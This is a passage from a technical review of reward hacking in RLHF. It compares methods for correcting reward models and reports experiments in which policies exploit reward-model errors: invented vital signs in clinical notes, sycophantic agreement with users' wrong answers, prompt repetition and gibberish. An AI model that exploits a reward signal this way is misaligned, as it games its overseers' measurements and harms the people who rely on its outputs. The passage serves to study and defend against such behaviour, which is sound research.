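The two sides are equal if the reward model can represent the true reward. The true reward minimizes the loss under every policy, and a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so unlimited samples from the starting policy would eventually be enough to identify it. A reward model that can't represent the true reward must make errors somewhere, and it makes the largest ones on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. More labels from the same policy only bring it closer to the same imperfect fit. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, because the inputs change while the rule that labels them stays the same, and the model is too simple to represent that rule.

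Reweighting is therefore a narrower test than collecting fresh labels. With plenty of data, it helps only if the reward model is misspecified. It also requires that the old data include some answers like the current ones. For example, if nobody labelled any 800-word answers, reweighting cannot give them more weight.

### Importance weights and their cost

The correction multiplies each old comparison's loss by an importance weight, which is how much likelier the pair of answers is under the current policy than under the starting policy:

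$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The prompt's probability and the labeller's chance of preferring $y_w$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The average weighted loss on starting-policy samples then equals, in expectation, the ordinary loss on current-policy samples.

Suppose answers are 100, 300 or 500 words long, with 300 the best length and 100 the worst, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The starting policy writes these lengths 60, 35 and 5 percent of the time. Only 3.5 percent of its pairs compare 300 words with 500, so the fitted line slopes up. The current policy writes the same lengths 5, 45 and 50 percent of the time. Giving each 300-against-500 pair a weight of about 12.9 raises the share of such pairs to 45 percent, and the line then slopes down. It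 now wrongly scores 100-word answers highest, but the current policy seldom writes those.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains with $N$ labels. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss on the dataset, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

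The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random labels on $N$ comparisons. It shrinks as $N$ grows, so with enough labels the weighted reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy.

The factor $W$ multiplies both terms of the bound. Since the terms typically shrink with the square root of $N$, keeping the same guarantee when $W$ doubles takes four times as many labels. $W$ also grows exponentially as the policies move apart. If every token in two 50-token summaries is twice as likely under the current policy, that pair's weight is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A few such pairs would outweigh hundreds of thousands of others. The bound is a worst case, but it becomes useless for policies that are far apart, which is when the correction matters most. The bound also measures how far the trained reward model is from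 the best one of the same form, so even a perfect correction leaves the error due to misspecification.

The method worked in a toy experiment under good conditions. The policy chose points in a square, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model with the full weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages. The starting policy's samples were spread over most of the square, so the old labels already covered the points the policy would later choose. With text, the starting policy's samples cover a far smaller part of what a policy might write.

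### Results on summaries and chat

The language experiments used Reddit summaries and a shortened version of the AlpacaFarm instructions. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries from the starting policy, far more than the few thousand labels in the four-round simulation. After 100,000 PPO samples, the researchers computed weights for the old comparisons, retrained the reward model and continued training the current policy. In the three-stage runs, they did this a second time.

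At each retraining, they also moved the KL reference to the current policy, because the corrected reward model should be most accurate there. They reset the optimizer and PPO's value network, which estimates how much reward to expect.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to the reference answer in the dataset.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | Fixed reward model | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
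|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat PPO in every setting, by 9 to 28 points on summaries after three stages but by only about 3 on chat. The first row averages three seeds, and the other rows are single runs. The 28-point gain is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy than with the smaller one, and the researchers had not tuned the KL penalty. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge for Pythia 1B summaries, the win rate was 57.0 percent with PPO and 70.4 percent with three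 stages of OCRM.

### Most of the gain came with the KL reference

To separate the changes, Ackermann and colleagues ran partial versions of the method on summaries with Pythia 1B, using one seed.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL reference moved, original reward model kept | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

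Moving the reference produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO. If the two contributions are additive, the retrained reward model accounts for at most 1.1 points, or about an eighth of the gain. For three stages, the remainder is 4.2 of 12.1 points, or about a third, but some of that may come from moving the reference a second time. The researchers don't specify how often it moved in the run with the original reward model. Win rates in the main summarization experiment had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds, so the 1.1 points could easily be noise. No run tested reweighting alone by retraining the reward model while keeping the reference fixed.

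In longer runs, the win rate rose to 74.4 percent with four stages and 74.9 percent with five. But the reference moved at every stage in those runs too, so they don't settle the question.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) returned to the same summarization task but did not retrain the reward model. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt with their average and so needs no value network. Moving the reference every 200 steps raised Pythia 1B from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. That is higher than OCRM's 73.6 percent, although the algorithm and penalty tuning differed. Pythia 2.8B rose from 68.5 to 76.4 percent, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B stayed at about 82 percent.

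In theory, moving the reference with a frozen reward model should do no more than weaken the KL penalty. Each stage's exact optimum multiplies the last policy by $e^{r/\tau}$, so after $i$ stages

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{i\,r(x,y)/\tau},$$

which is also the optimum of a single run with penalty $\tau/i$. Yet in the 2026 experiments, no weaker fixed penalty matched the moved reference. A penalty that fell to $\tau/i$ at stage $i$ closed only part of the gap.

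The 2026 paper's explanation is that a moving reference leads training to regions where small changes in the policy hardly change its score. True quality should rarely differ much between two nearly identical answers, so a sharp peak in the score is probably an error. Ackermann and colleagues used the gold model to label samples from the current policy and found that the frozen reward model's loss rose early in each stage, then fell as training continued after the score levelled off. The proof behind this explanation assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and the score can still be wrong in a flat region.

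The measurements do not fit well with a simple distribution-shift explanation, in which the reward model gets steadily worse as the policy moves away from the labelled data. In one run, a fixed reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs during part of training. In another, a strong penalty on the size of the policy's gradients pushed the reward model's loss on current outputs below its loss on the starting policy's outputs. Since a reward model can improve on the policy's outputs without retraining, an experimenter who saw the loss fall after retraining could wrongly credit the new reward model.

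The moved reference doesn't always help. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller, it scored half a point higher than a fixed reference for the smallest Qwen model, but half a point and 3.6 points lower for two larger ones. OCRM's gains on chat were also small, as we would expect if the moved reference produced most of its improvement, though the labellers differed.

Other teams' results may contain the same confound. Several training recipes now update the KL reference during training, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026).

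### Weights that barely differ

The weights in the language experiments were also much weaker than the formula suggests. Because raw weights vary so wildly, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to a small power, $\eta = 0.001$. They combined this with a second adjustment that compares the current policy with a mixture of both policies, giving

$$w_{\text{used}} = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

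A pair whose log-ratio is 100 nats has become about $10^{43}$ times likelier, but the exponent alone reduces its weight from $e^{100}$ to $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, so it counts for only about 10 percent more. The mixture limits the upward adjustment further, because the fraction in brackets can't exceed 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is about 1.002. A pair whose log-ratio is −100 nats still counts for about 10 percent less. In the example with three answer lengths, the exponent reduces the weight of 12.9 to 1.003, and the line still slopes up.

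They accept this because flattening reduces variance, which helps when data are limited, even though it adds bias. They also note that answers in the chat experiments have 106 tokens, so an exponent of 0.001 roughly gives the geometric mean of the token-by-token probability ratios, and they suggest this as a practical guideline. A per-token average is a sensible way to stop long answers from dominating. But the exact exponent would be 1/106, or about 0.009, for one answer, and half that for a pair. With an exponent of 1/106, a log-ratio of 100 nats would multiply a weight by about 2.6 instead of 1.1. The chosen exponent is five to nine times smaller than their rationale implies, and the error bound doesn't cover it because the bound is for unflattened weights.

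They also tried larger exponents, in two-stage runs without the mixture.

| Exponent $\eta$ | Effect of a 100-nat log-ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | ×1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | ×1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | ×2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | ×20 | 72.2% |

PPO reached 64.4 percent with the same model. Every setting beat that, as Ackermann and colleagues stress, but every setting also moved the KL reference. If the weights were producing the gain, the win rate should have visibly risen or fallen as the adjustment went from 10 percent to twentyfold, but it shows no trend.

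One obvious run is missing, with the exponent set to zero so that every old comparison gets the same weight and everything else stays the same. It would take little compute, since retraining a reward model took about 42 minutes in a run of nearly 11 hours. Equal weights might reproduce whatever the new reward model contributed, because two reward models trained on the same labels can make different chance errors if the data order or the initial output layer differs. A policy that has exploited one model's errors then loses that advantage under the other.

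The theory calls for a new correction after every policy update, but in the experiments, retraining every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining every 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset. That may be part of the reason, but longer stages also helped in the 2026 experiments, which used a frozen reward model and no value network.

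The toy experiment supports the idea that misspecification and distribution shift together cause overoptimization, and that retraining on old labels can partly undo it. The language experiments hardly test this idea, because the reweighting was very slight and the reference changed at the same time.

### Labels that the policy supplies itself

Old comparisons contain only answers from the starting policy, but a reward model can also train on the current policy's answers without anyone judging them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO, using only older preference labels. Policies trained this way learned faster and earned more true reward on a separate test set than policies trained against a fixed reward model.

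*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) presents RLP, a method that generates the missing labels. RLP first trains a reward model and a policy in the usual way, with 10,000 preference comparisons and LLaMA-7B, and then draws ten answers to each prompt from the optimized policy. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group holds at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and a random answer from the other groups becomes the rejected one. RLP then retrains the reward model on the original and synthetic comparisons and trains a new policy from the starting policy. The KL reference is the starting policy throughout, so RLP avoids OCRM's main confound.

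On AlpacaFarm, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8 percent with PPO to 50.2 percent when the judges were simulated, and from 55.1 to 57.4 percent when they were human. A variant without synthetic labels reached 49.1 and 56.5 percent. It trains the reward model to represent what two answers to the same prompt have in common, which seems at odds with the model's task of telling them apart, but it also keeps the ordinary preference loss. All these gains are small for a test with 805 prompts, where chance can move a win rate by a point or two.

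The synthetic labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Lang and colleagues also had the old reward model choose between two of the policy's answers. Those labels were 56 percent accurate and led to a win rate of 48.9 percent, a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the full method. Labels from the old reward model repeat its mistakes, so they can't have corrected errors that the policy was exploiting. Most of the full method's improvement may therefore have a cause other than better judgement of the new outputs, such as chance or a stabilizing effect of the extra training data.

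The method also did worse when Ackermann and colleagues tested it. They found no public code, so they wrote their own version and compared it with PPO in four settings. It beat PPO only on chat with Pythia 1B, by 23.6 to 21.3 percent. On summaries with the same model, it averaged 57.1 percent against PPO's 62.9, and its results varied widely between seeds. Their version used a slightly different grouping rule and, on summaries, trained on fewer samples than PPO, which may explain some of the shortfall.

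RLP assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is the best one. This is reasonable for questions with one right answer, and RLP mostly accepted prompts of that kind, such as requests for synonyms, and rejected open-ended ones. But an overoptimized policy often gives answers that exploit the reward model. If Anthropic's early policies had answered a mild complaint ten times and recommended therapy in eight of the answers, those eight would have formed the largest group, and the retrained reward model would have learned to prefer recommending therapy. The answer lengths in RLP's synthetic data suggest the same problem. PPO had already made the policy's answers longer than the starting policy's, yet the preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449.

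## The same number of labels on different samples

Reweighted and synthetic labels contain no new judgements of the answers that a policy is exploiting. Dandapanthula and colleagues did collect new judgements. They kept the number of labels the same in each version of their experiments and varied only which outputs received them:

- **Starting-policy samples.**
- **Optimized-policy samples**, from a policy trained against the uncorrected reward model.
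- **Envelope samples**, drawn from the optimized policy in a way that favours the outputs it rarely produces.

The researchers used the labels to correct the reward model and then trained the starting policy against the corrected model, so the reset and the KL reference were the same for every version. The paper uses "on-policy" for labels on samples from the starting policy, so its finding that these labels fail supports iterated RLHF.

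### The coverage factor

The paper includes a bound on how much harm a corrected reward model can still do. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the corrected reward model and $q$ the distribution of the labelled outputs. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty. The best achievable policy, $\pi_h$, comes from optimizing the true reward, while the developer gets $\pi_r$. The difference in $J$ between them is the regret, and it satisfies

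$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \le \frac{C}{2\tau}\,\operatorname{Var}_q(h-r), \qquad C = \max_{t \in [0,1]}\,\max_y\, \frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy obtained by optimizing the blended reward $(1-t)\,r + t\,h$, so it moves from $\pi_r$ to $\pi_h$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The variance measures how wrong the reward model still is on the kind of outputs that were labelled. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between an output's frequency under any of these policies and its frequency among the labelled samples. If a policy gives an output 60 percent of the time and that output makes up 1 percent of the labelled samples, $C$ is at least 60. Similar quantities come from offline reinforcement learning. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) explains that coverage of the best policy there determines how much data is needed to find it.

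In the earlier case, the starting policy gives a bad output 1 percent of the time, the reward model overrates that output by two points, and optimization with $\tau = 0.2$ raises its share to 60 percent. Before any correction, the variance of the error is 0.04 on starting-policy samples and 0.96 on optimized-policy samples, and the coverage factors are 60 and 2.5, respectively. Multiplying each variance by its coverage factor gives about 2.4 in both cases, so the two bounds are nearly equal even though the error variance is 24 times smaller on starting-policy samples. Both bounds are loose, at about 6 when the actual regret is about 1. Labels expose the error faster on optimized-policy samples because more than half of those samples are the bad output, compared with 1 percent of starting-policy samples.

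Nobody can calculate $C$ in practice, because it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true and corrected rewards both lie within a limited distance of the current reward model. For each output, they find the highest probability that optimizing any reward in that range could give it, and they sample outputs in proportion to those probabilities. The resulting distribution is the envelope, and they prove that it has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any sampling rule. To draw from it, they sample from the optimized policy and keep each output with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. They acknowledge that the distance assumption usually can't be checked.

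### Eight labelled clinical notes

In the first experiment, the policy was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits. The reward model, the larger Qwen3-8B, scored the notes for completeness against a nine-item rubric. The reward model gave credit for vital signs even when the policy had made them up. In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings, and received full marks.

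In each version, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the rubric. The revised reward model then ranked a fixed pool of notes from the starting policy. The researchers used pairs from this ranking to train the policy for 64 updates with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of outputs. Each version's three runs together produced 192 test notes. A "severe fabrication" is a note with at least three invented numerical vital signs.

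| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe fabrications | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 29 of 192 | 0.589 | 6.72 |
| Optimized policy | 1 of 192 | 0.680 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 4 of 192 | 0.666 | 4.62 |

Before training, the policy had 1 severe fabrication in 64 notes and a quality of 0.651, so training with starting-policy labels made the notes worse. In the only run that included a version without labels, that version's policy produced 15 severe fabrications in 64 notes, compared with 13 with starting-policy labels and none with envelope labels.

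The difference took time to appear. After 32 updates, the severe fabrication rate was 0.5 percent with both starting-policy and envelope labels. By 128 updates, it was 19.8 percent with starting-policy labels and 1.0 percent with envelope labels.

The two versions were compared after equal numbers of updates, not at equal KL distance, so the envelope version could look better partly because its policy had moved less. Consistent with this, the original reward model's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.860 with starting-policy labels but only to 0.846 with envelope labels. However, doubling the envelope version's training to 128 updates did not increase its severe fabrications, so distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

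Randomness in training adds another uncertainty. The researchers took the starting-policy and envelope rubrics from one run and trained two more policies against each. The new policies produced 15 severe fabrications out of 128 with the starting-policy rubric and 10 out of 128 with the envelope rubric, compared with 13 out of 64 and none for the original policies. The effect had the same direction, but its size varied a lot.

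Starting-policy labels seem to have revealed part of the problem, because every revised rubric included rules against unsupported claims. The rubrics based on starting-policy notes only reduced or capped the score for invented vital signs, while those based on envelope notes set it to zero. The samples therefore affected how strictly the editing model penalized the exploit. The experiment can't show whether the envelope improves on ordinary optimized-policy samples, because 17 of the 24 notes were the same under both sampling rules.

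An earlier version with different models gave a similar result in a single run. The rate of severe fabrications rose from 0.8 percent to 22.1 percent under the uncorrected reward model. It ended at 17.4 percent with starting-policy labels and 0.2 percent with envelope labels.

No physician reviewed the notes. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and evaluated the finished policies, so any mistake it made consistently would affect both. The fabrication counts are probably more reliable than the quality scores, because a model can check a number against a transcript more easily than it can judge a whole note.

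### Counting the draws

The second experiment removed the randomness of training by calculating the optimized policy exactly from the two answers' probabilities and scores. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and could choose only between that answer and the correct one. It also saw a factual hint, and before optimization it was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. The researchers prompted the reward model to favour agreement with the user, which is different from having human labellers who prefer agreement. With $\tau = 0.25$, the optimized policy was wrong 37.7 percent of the time.

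Each label replaced the reward model's score for one answer with the true reward. There were 58 questions with two answers each, so there were 116 answers to label. Samples often repeated an answer that already had a label, which used up a draw without adding information.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error rate after 256 draws | Draws needed to label every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | At least 14,200 |
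| Optimized policy | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Repeated answers don't explain the whole difference. With 58 distinct answers labelled, the error rate was still 36.9 percent for starting-policy samples, compared with 21.6 percent for optimized-policy samples and 19.4 percent for the envelope. The first 58 distinct answers from the starting policy were nearly all correct, and labelling them didn't fix the reward model's overrating of wrong answers.

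A theorem in the paper predicts how many labels are needed. If the reward model overrates $K$ separate bad outputs, any sampling rule needs on the order of $K \log K$ draws to find nearly all of them, as in collecting a full set of cards from random packets. If the bad outputs make up a share $\epsilon$ of the starting policy's samples, finding them by labelling those samples takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many draws. With $\epsilon$ at 3.1 percent, that is a factor of 32, close to the experiment's ratio of at least 14,200 to 450.

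Of the experiments so far, this one demonstrates missing coverage most clearly. The corrected reward was a lookup table with a separate entry for each answer, so it could represent the true reward exactly. The labels were correct, and each source contributed the same number. Neither misspecification nor a shared blind spot could have caused the remaining errors.

The lookup table also makes the task unlike ordinary reward modelling. Labelling one wrong answer did nothing to correct the next, whereas a neural network might learn from a few examples that agreement isn't the same as accuracy. It might also learn to penalize users' correct suggestions. The draw counts are therefore a poor guide to how many labels a chat model would need.

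### When optimized-policy samples miss most of the errors

Retraining on samples from the optimized policy worked well in both experiments, but the paper finds that the reward model in those experiments overrated the bad outputs to similar degrees. Dandapanthula and colleagues made the errors unequal in a simulation. Four bad outputs had a true reward of −1 but reward model scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Together they made up 1 percent of the starting policy's outputs. The rest were good outputs with a true reward and score of 0.

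With $\tau = 0.5$, a three-point advantage in score multiplies an output's odds by $e^6$, or about 400. The optimized policy therefore produced the worst output almost every time and the second worst only about once in 400 samples. Even 64 labels on its samples usually corrected the score of only the worst output. The next policy could then exploit the second worst, which by the same formula would make up about 96 percent of its outputs. The regret started at about 4.0 and stayed above 3.4 for every number of labels. Drawing half the samples from the starting policy didn't help, because that policy rarely produced any of the bad outputs.

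Envelope labels brought the regret below 0.2 with 64 labels. But the envelope favours all rare outputs, including harmless ones, so it needed more labels as the researchers added good outputs. Removing more than 90 percent of the regret took 16 labels with one good output and 64 with 13. Text has far more harmless rare outputs than that, and labelling them might use up the label budget for a real chat model.

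Sampling from the envelope can also be impractical. In the simulation with unequal errors, rejection sampling from the optimized policy would have required about 13 million draws for each sample kept. The alternative is to train a policy to produce envelope samples, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have demonstrated this only in settings where they could list every possible output.

### Repairing four exploits one at a time

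The simulation corrected the reward model once, and the paper leaves repeated corrections for future work. A simplified version of the calculation shows what repeated corrections would do.

Suppose the starting policy gives a good output 96 percent of the time and each of four bad outputs 1 percent of the time. The good output has a true reward and score of 0. The bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the reward model again scores them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With $\tau = 1$, an output's probability under the optimized policy is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}}$. The total is

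$$0.96 + 0.01\,(e^8 + e^5 + e^3 + e^{1.5}) \approx 0.96 + 29.81 + 1.48 + 0.20 + 0.04 \approx 32.5,$$

so the worst output takes $29.81/32.5$, or 92 percent. The labeller sees it and correctly marks it down, its score falls to −1, and the policy goes back to the starting policy and trains again. Repeating these steps gives the following results.

| Outputs corrected so far | Share of the most overrated output left | Share of all bad outputs | Average score | Average true reward |
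|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 7.6 | −0.97 |
| The worst | 55% | 64% | 3.0 | −0.64 |
| The worst two | 17% | 21% | 0.5 | −0.21 |
| The worst three | 4% | 5.5% | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| All four | None left | 1.5% | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Each correction removes one exploit, and another becomes the policy's main exploit in the next round. The errors behind these exploits were all in the first reward model. Since the labels are always correct and the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, new exploits appear only because the labelled samples haven't yet included them. To someone reading the outputs, though, the policy would look as if it were searching for new ways around each repair.

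The average score falls in every round while the true reward rises, so a team that watched only the score would think its policies were getting worse. After three corrections, the policy is still slightly worse than the starting policy, whose average true reward is −0.04. It becomes better than the starting policy only after the fourth correction.

The loop needs only about 30 labels on average, because finding the most overrated output takes about 1, 2, 6 and 23 draws in the four rounds. Finding all four outputs among starting-policy samples would take about 200 draws. Finding them among the first optimized policy's samples would take more than 700, because the fourth output appears there only about once in 725 samples. Optimized-policy samples are therefore the most efficient source if the team retrains after each discovery, but the least efficient if it collects one large batch.

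This count includes labels but not the four training runs that four rounds require. A real team would also label hundreds or thousands of samples in each round. A batch of 100 samples from the first optimized policy would almost certainly include both the worst and second-worst outputs, and would have nearly an even chance of including the third-worst. Larger batches therefore repair several exploits at once and reduce the number of rounds needed.

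### Retraining after every 64 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested frequent retraining at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 labels. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulated the labeller. It also evaluated the finished policies, so it could not reveal a shared blind spot. The researchers compared four ways of spending the labels:

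- **Offline:** label only starting-policy samples, then train the reward model and the policy once.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 labels, retrain the reward model on all labels so far, train a new policy from the starting policy, and label that policy's samples next.
- **Online:** update both models after every 64 labels.
- **Information-directed:** update as in the online version, but draw 16 answers to each prompt and label the pair whose comparison the reward model is least certain about.

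With the same number of labels, all three alternatives did much better than offline training. The periodic version is the fairest comparison because it uses the same training methods as offline training and differs mainly in where the labelled answers come from.

The largest gain came from information-directed sampling, which needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. To measure uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model and looked for pairs on which the networks disagreed most. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), online RLHF usually relies on the policy's randomness to produce informative answers. If one exploit dominates the policy's answers, randomness rarely produces the others. Choosing uncertain pairs could help find them, much as the envelope favours rare outputs, but it would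 miss any exploit that all 100 networks overrate by similar amounts.

But better samples don't explain all of the tenfold saving. The online and information-directed versions also trained the policy differently, on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, and they included a small change to the policy update. Without that change, online training improved the policy for a while and then collapsed, even though the reward model kept getting fresh labels on the current policy's answers.

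The change adds a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer. Normally, if the reward model gives the first of two answers a probability $p$ of winning, training pushes the policy's probability of producing that answer up in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and pushes the second answer's down by the same amount. With the constant, the total push is slightly upward. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this works. One possibility is that pushing answers down moves probability to answers that nobody has sampled, and the constant counteracts this.

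Whatever the reason, they prevented the collapse without changing the labels or how the reward model learned from them. So a policy that gets worse despite fresh labels doesn't necessarily have a bad reward model. An experimenter who saw only the collapse could easily have blamed adversarial dynamics.

### Whether the harm shrinks

Missing coverage alone can produce a series of new exploits, as in the example with four bad outputs. New exploits that appear after retraining in a real run are therefore not by themselves evidence of shared blind spots or adversarial dynamics. The amount of harm in each round is more informative. In the example, the share of bad outputs falls from 97 percent to 1.5 percent over four corrections, whereas under adversarial dynamics each new exploit would do about as much damage as the last.

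*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the harm shrinks on average under certain conditions. In each round of the method, the labeller compares one answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The reward model is then refitted to all the labels so far, and the next policy is the exact optimum against it. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the total regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so the average regret per round is a fifth as large over 100 rounds as over 10.

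This result supports the ordinary loop, since the method doesn't specifically seek out rare or uncertain outputs. The KL penalty keeps every policy close enough to the reference policy that no output becomes too rare to be labeled eventually. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 148 when $\tau = 0.2$ and about 485 million when $\tau = 0.05$. With a weak penalty, a very long series of harmful exploits could therefore occur before the bound guarantees improvement. Wu and colleagues tested the method only in small simulations with six possible answers.

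Harm that doesn't shrink is also weaker evidence against missing coverage than it seems. Suppose that bad outputs still make up 4 percent of the starting policy's samples, but there are 1,000 different ones instead of four, and the reward model scores each of them 8. After the labeller corrects 900 of them, the optimized policy still gives bad outputs 93 percent of the time. The labeller has to correct more than 99 percent of them before good outputs become the majority. For most of that time, the results would look just like adversarial dynamics, even though the number of errors was falling steadily.

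Developers have to track both the new exploit and the true reward to measure the harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) classifies attempts to remove a reward model's bias by both. When another bias grows, it calls the result a contaminated success if the true reward still rises, and bias substitution if the true reward stays flat or falls. In the example with four bad outputs, the first three corrections are contaminated successes. The fourth is a plain success because no overrated output remains.

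They also produced bias substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. At the strongest penalty, answers shortened from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty was written by hand and used no new labels on the policy's answers, so the result doesn't show that retraining would have done the same. Labels on the overconfident answers might have corrected the new problem too.

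Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a real improvement, a contaminated success and a harmful substitution can give identical results on such a test, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The difference shows only in the outputs of a policy trained against the corrected reward model. A team that wants to know whether exploits are becoming less harmful therefore has to train a policy after each correction and evaluate its outputs.

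## Reward models retrained on their own exploits

Two teams have corrected a reward model with examples of its own exploits and then trained a policy against the corrected model, with results that seem to conflict. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at Nvidia found that a policy could train two to three times as long before its answers became worse than the starting model's (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025). Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at Sword Health saw the answers improve and then decline, much as they had before the correction (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

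### Searching for exploits in advance

Bukharin and colleagues searched for exploits directly instead of waiting for ordinary training to produce them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. A large disagreement suggests that an answer is unlike the labelled data and that at least one of the scores is wrong. They checked this against a gold reward model. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score among the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the separate policy's answers, where disagreements were much larger.

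The search found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79 to 100 percent of these exploits, depending on the reward model.

The researchers paired each exploit with an above-average-scoring answer from the starting policy and marked the exploit as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. They stopped after two rounds because the search no longer succeeded.

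The researchers then used the retrained reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the gold score fell much less than usual late in training, but its peak was only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model. In a separate experiment on human preference data, language-model judges rated the policy above the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in an ordinary run.

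Those judges may have missed some of the hacking. One of them, Llama 405B, had confirmed only 24 percent of the exploits found in one of the published reward models, while people confirmed 83 percent. Part of that gap may come from a stricter rule for Llama 405B, which had to prefer the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers were shown.

The same experiments also tested RRM, a method that adds pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt. RRM added at least twice as many pairs as the original dataset held. It made training more stable, but not as stable as Adv-RM did, so the benefit of the exploits can't come from data volume alone. Using many more than 1,000 exploit pairs hurt performance, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect this is because the exploits resemble one another.

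### Exploits from a counselling model

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. To measure quality separately, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to a simulated patient and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 to 6. The rating peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. Ratings of the same conversations by two other judge models fell from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36.

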